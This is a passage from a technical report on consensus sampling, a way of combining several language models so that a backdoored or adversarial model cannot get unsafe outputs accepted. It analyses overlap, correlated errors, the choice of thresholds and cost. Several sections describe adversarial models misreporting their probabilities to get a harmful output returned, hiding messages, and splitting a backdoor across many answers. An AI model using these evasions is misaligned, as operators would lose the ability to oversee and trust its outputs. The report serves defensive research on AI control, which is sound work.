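The larger pair's true overlap is higher than the figure in the last row, because some differences cancel out, as in the two-word example. The same experiment gives a rough upper limit. The smaller of two probabilities never exceeds their geometric mean, so the results for the geometric average imply that 500-token texts overlap by at most about one in 23,000, if every token is typical. At that limit, a hundred rounds would produce an answer about once in 230 runs. These models are very small by current standards. The larger pair overlapped more than the smaller one, but Vyas and colleagues caution that this trend needs testing on larger models.

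Low overlap did little harm in the copyright setting. The combined model there rescales at every token and never abstains, so it could be up to 2¹¹⁴ times as likely as a safe model to write a given 500-token text. That is tolerable when the safe model's probability of writing the text is around 2⁻¹⁶¹². But a planted vulnerability can take many forms, and a safe model might produce one by accident once in a million answers. Multiplying that probability by 2¹¹⁴ gives an upper bound above 1, which provides no useful guarantee.

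Kalai and colleagues accept that ordinary language models may overlap very little, but argue that small differences need not build up over a text, because a good model tends to continue whatever convention the text began with. Suppose one model uses British spelling 60% of the time and another 40%. If each chooses a spelling convention once per text, the models overlap by 80% however long the texts are. If each instead chooses separately for each of 100 words, the overlap is about 4%.

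### Making models agree more

Kalai and colleagues suggest several ways to raise overlap but don't report tests of them. One is to restrict the answers, since models overlap more when they return a yes or no, a chemical formula or a name. Another is to run a single model under several system instructions, each written to prevent a different kind of harm. That would give plenty of overlap, but any backdoor in the model would be in every member of the group.

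Their more ambitious idea is to steer all the models towards one "canonical" distribution, such as that of a small model too weak to plant hidden messages. Each large model would write a short hint, and the small model would write an answer from it. The group would then consist of the small model under n different hints, so the small model would always choose the wording. An adversarial model could put harmful instructions in its hint, but the small model would be unlikely to write the resulting text under the other hints, so the rule would usually reject it. Alternatively, the large models could check the small model's drafts, or developers could train the large models to stay close to the small model's distribution.

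Vyas and colleagues did something similar with images. They gave their models the same random noise during training, which made the models' pictures more alike without showing any model a training image it wasn't meant to see.

All of these methods make the models more similar, which conflicts with the requirement that they fail independently. Kalai and colleagues expect independent failures to be more likely when models come from different groups or training methods. A shared small model would be a single point of failure. The ideal set of models would agree closely on safe outputs and differ on unsafe ones, but no one appears to have trained such a set.

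### True probabilities for any text

In every round, each model has to supply its probability for a text that another model may have written. An interface that gives probabilities only for the model's own answers is therefore not enough. One that lists only the few most likely tokens at each step is not enough either, because the text may contain others. Operators can always get the probabilities they need from open-weight models, which they can run themselves. The published tests of consensus sampling and the trace phase on real models all used open-weight models. An operator who wants to include a closed commercial model has to check whether its provider will score text that the customer supplies.

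For some models, the probability of an output is hard to obtain. Diffusion models make a picture by removing noise in many steps, and many paths can lead to the same picture. The picture's probability is the sum over all those paths, which is too hard to calculate, so Vyas and colleagues compared the probabilities of whole paths instead. They think this is partly why they needed a threshold as high as 500 bits. Language models that write out their reasoning before answering have the same problem, because many chains of reasoning can lead to one answer. Treating the reasoning as part of the output solves it, but makes the text much longer and the overlap smaller.

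Models also divide text into tokens differently, so token-by-token methods must match the vocabularies, for example by merging them, before combining probabilities. Consensus sampling has less trouble, because each model can divide a finished text into its own tokens and multiply their probabilities. However, a model can often produce the same text from several token sequences, and the text's probability is the sum over all of them, so scoring only the usual sequence underestimates it. The byte-level method of Chan and colleagues gives the models a common alphabet of bytes, but it is much slower.

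Sampling settings can cause much larger errors. Suppose a provider samples at temperature 0.7 but reports probabilities at temperature 1. If the likelier of two tokens has a reported probability of 0.8, the sampler picks it 88% of the time. For a text of 200 such tokens, the reported probability is too low by a factor of about 140 million.

### A model that misreports

The guarantee holds for an adversarial model with any distribution, as long as the model samples from the distribution it reports. Otherwise, the model can often return a harmful output without lowering that output's chance of being accepted.

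In the five-model example, suppose models 1 to 3 each give U a probability of one in a million. Models 4 and 5 always return U, but they also report one in a million for it, and they report zero for A and B. Because all five reported probabilities for U are the same, its acceptance probability is 1. Each round returns U 40% of the time, returns A or B 27% of the time, and rejects its candidate the remaining third of the time. Within three rounds, the group returns U in 57.8% of runs, compared with 40% for the mixture. With truthful reports, the guarantee would have limited the chance of returning U to three in a million.

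Operators can best defend against false reports by running the models themselves, so that the same calculation produces both the samples and the scores. If a provider reports its model's complete next-token distribution, the operator can instead draw each token from that distribution, which guarantees that the reported probability of the draw is correct. Otherwise, the operator can catch only crude lies, such as a reported probability of one in a million for a text that comes up twice in ten draws. An adversarial model could avoid this test by varying its wording. The tamper-proof records that *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* suggests would preserve a false report but wouldn't reveal that it was false.

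### Models that fail together

An operator who assumes that most of the models will be safe on any given prompt is usually assuming that they fail independently. Suppose each of five models is unsafe on 5% of prompts. If their failures are independent, fewer than three models are safe on only 0.12% of prompts. If each is still unsafe on 5% of prompts, but all five fail together on 2% and independently on the rest, that share rises to 2.03%, more than 17 times as high. Adding models can't bring it below 2%.

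Language models share many of their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions from Stanford's Helm leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42.3% of the time on the Hugging Face questions and 60% on Helm, compared with 12.7% and 33.3% if they had picked wrong answers at random.

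Some of this agreement probably comes from tempting wrong options, which would also mislead people. But Kim and colleagues found that models agreed more when they shared a developer or underlying architecture, and that more accurate models agreed more even when they shared neither. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although neither company had publicly stated a connection.

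The fact that models come from different companies is weak evidence that they are independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) notes that companies train on overlapping public data, start from common base models and test against the same benchmarks. An attacker who poisons a widely used data collection could plant the same backdoor in several models at once, so having to get the trigger into more than n − s models may be less of an obstacle than it seems.

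Later studies found varying overlap in models' errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. In *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025), correlations between five models' successes on 500 calculation problems ranged from about 0.38 to 0.65, so these models shared only some of their failures.

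Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, calculated how much correlation limits a group on yes-or-no questions. They assumed that every model has accuracy α and that a shared normally distributed factor, such as the difficulty of the question, links all the models' errors with correlation ρ. Even with infinitely many models and the best possible combining rule, the error rate doesn't fall below

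Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) / √ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For models that are 90% accurate, this floor is 0.5% at ρ = 0.25 and 3.5% at ρ = 0.5.

### The co-failure ceiling

Even that calculation may be too optimistic. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) measured how often every model in a group is wrong on the same question, and called this rate β. A rule that returns one of the models' answers can't be right more often than 1 − β, whatever weights it uses.

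The main test used 67 models from 21 providers on the competition problems in MATH-500. The programming test used 18 models, and the multiple-choice test on GPQA-Diamond's science questions used 52.

| Test | All models wrong | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 17 of 330 | 5.2% | 3.0–8.1% |
| MATH-Hard | 13 of 298 | 4.4% | 2.3–7.3% |
| Competitive programming | 5 of 63 | 7.9% | 2.6–17.6% |
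| GPQA-Diamond, multiple choice | 0 of 130 | 0% | up to about 3% |
| GPQA-Diamond, free response | 10 of 79 | 12.7% | 6.2–22.0% |

The last two rows show that question format matters a great deal. If 52 models guessed at random among four options, they would all be wrong on only about three questions in ten million, so multiple-choice tests can hide shared ignorance.

Chen also fitted a model of normally distributed errors to the correlations between every pair of models. It predicted that all 67 models would fail together on 2.3% of the MATH-500 problems, less than half the observed rate. Pairwise correlations don't determine how often a whole group fails. Suppose three models are each wrong on half of all questions, and any two are both wrong on a quarter. All three could be wrong on a quarter of the questions and exactly one on the rest, or none could be wrong on a quarter and exactly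 two on the rest. Every pair's errors are uncorrelated in both cases, but β is 25% in the first and zero in the second.

The exact rates are uncertain because they depend on a handful of questions and because, as Chen notes, the automatic grading was sensitive to how models presented their answers. The best of the 67 models scored only 83.6% on MATH-500, not far above the 77.6% that SAFE reached in 2025. If the grader rejected correct answers because of their format, or if the answer key was wrong, some apparent joint failures would be errors in the test. Consensus sampling could also slightly exceed the ceiling, because it draws several candidates and might get a correct one from a model that was wrong the first time.

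Safety depends partly on whether the models fail in the same way. Consensus sampling usually abstains when the models are all wrong but give different long answers, because their overlap is small, but it passes an unsafe answer that they all favour. The agreement on wrong answers that Kim and colleagues measured is therefore more relevant than β, but it comes from questions with only a few possible answers. All of these studies also measure ordinary mistakes, not how often models from different companies would hide the same vulnerability in a program.

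### Setting s too high or too low

Kalai and colleagues call the assumption that s models are safe "neither trivial nor inherently justified". The number of safe models can change from prompt to prompt. The harm from a wrong s depends on how close the group is to losing its safe majority.

This example uses 19 models and nine rounds. The safe models have identical distributions and never return U, while the adversarial models always return U. Each cell shows the shares of safe answers, unsafe answers and abstentions under consensus sampling.

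| Adversarial models | s = 9 | s = 10 | s = 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.5%, 0%, 0.5% | 99.8%, 0%, 0.2% | 99.9%, 0%, 0.1% |
| 9 | 0%, 0%, 100% | 61.3%, 0%, 38.7% | 62.9%, 31.4%, 5.7% |
| 10 | 0%, 0%, 100% | 0%, 61.3%, 38.7% | 31.4%, 62.9%, 5.7% |

With five adversarial models, the choice of s hardly matters. With nine, only s = 10 gives useful answers without ever returning U. When a tenth model is adversarial, s = 10 returns U in 61.3% of runs and no longer returns any safe answers.

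Setting s too low is safer than setting it too high, because the group then returns no answer. The smallest majority, here ten, is still a sensible default because it is the lowest setting at which a safe majority with overlapping distributions can stop an attacker from preventing the group from answering. Reliable Consensus Sampling doesn't have this safety margin. With s = 9 and nine adversarial models, every run would reach the trace phase, and the algorithm would return U 99.7% of the time if the safe models vary their answers.

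### Many answers in a row

The R-robustness guarantee covers one answer at a time. When a single answer can cause harm, the risks add up across answers. If the limit on risk is one in 100,000 per answer, a service that gives 10,000 answers a day could return up to 37 unsafe answers a year, compared with about four from a single safe model with a risk of one in a million.

The multiplier compounds when harm requires a particular series of answers. Suppose A and B are each harmless alone, but 20 Bs in a row form something dangerous, such as a program with a backdoor spread across 20 files. The three safe models choose B half the time on average, so they would write this series about once in a million attempts. When models 4 and 5 put all their probability on B, it makes up 79% of accepted answers. A series of 20 accepted answers is then all B about once in 113 attempts, roughly 9,000 times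 as often.

The guarantee allows a factor of R at each step, so over 20 steps with R = 3 the total factor can reach 3²⁰, about 3.5 billion. An operator could treat all 20 answers as one long output, so that R applies only once, but the models would then have to overlap on the whole series, and overlap shrinks with length. Kalai and colleagues leave open the extension to repeated interactions, including AI agents that take many steps.

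### What an answer costs

Each answer takes at most R samples and n × R probability calculations. Most runs stop earlier, and the average number of rounds is

(1 − (1 − Z)^R) / Z

The last row of the table uses the 19-model group above with nine adversarial models and s = 10, for which Z is 0.1.

| Group | Most samples | Most calculations | Average samples | Average calculations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
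| 5 models, 3 rounds | 3 | 15 | 2.3 | 11 |
| 5 models, 10 rounds | 10 | 50 | 3.6 | 18 |
| 19 models, 9 rounds | 9 | 171 | 6.1 | 116 |

One calculation per round needs no extra work, because the model that wrote the candidate computed its probability while writing it. The other calculations take less time than writing, since a language model can process all the tokens of a finished text at once but has to write them one by one. They still require about as much arithmetic as writing, so with models of equal size, the five-model group with three rounds uses around 11 times the computing power of a single model. The operator also has to keep all five models in memory or reload them for every round.

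The computation is manageable when the models overlap. The image test by Kalai and colleagues took about 35 minutes of GPU time in total. But the average number of samples per accepted answer is 1/Z, so an overlap of one in 23,000 means 23,000 samples. Chan and colleagues also cite a proof that importance sampling, the simplest form of the method they use, needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the target distribution and the one it samples from.
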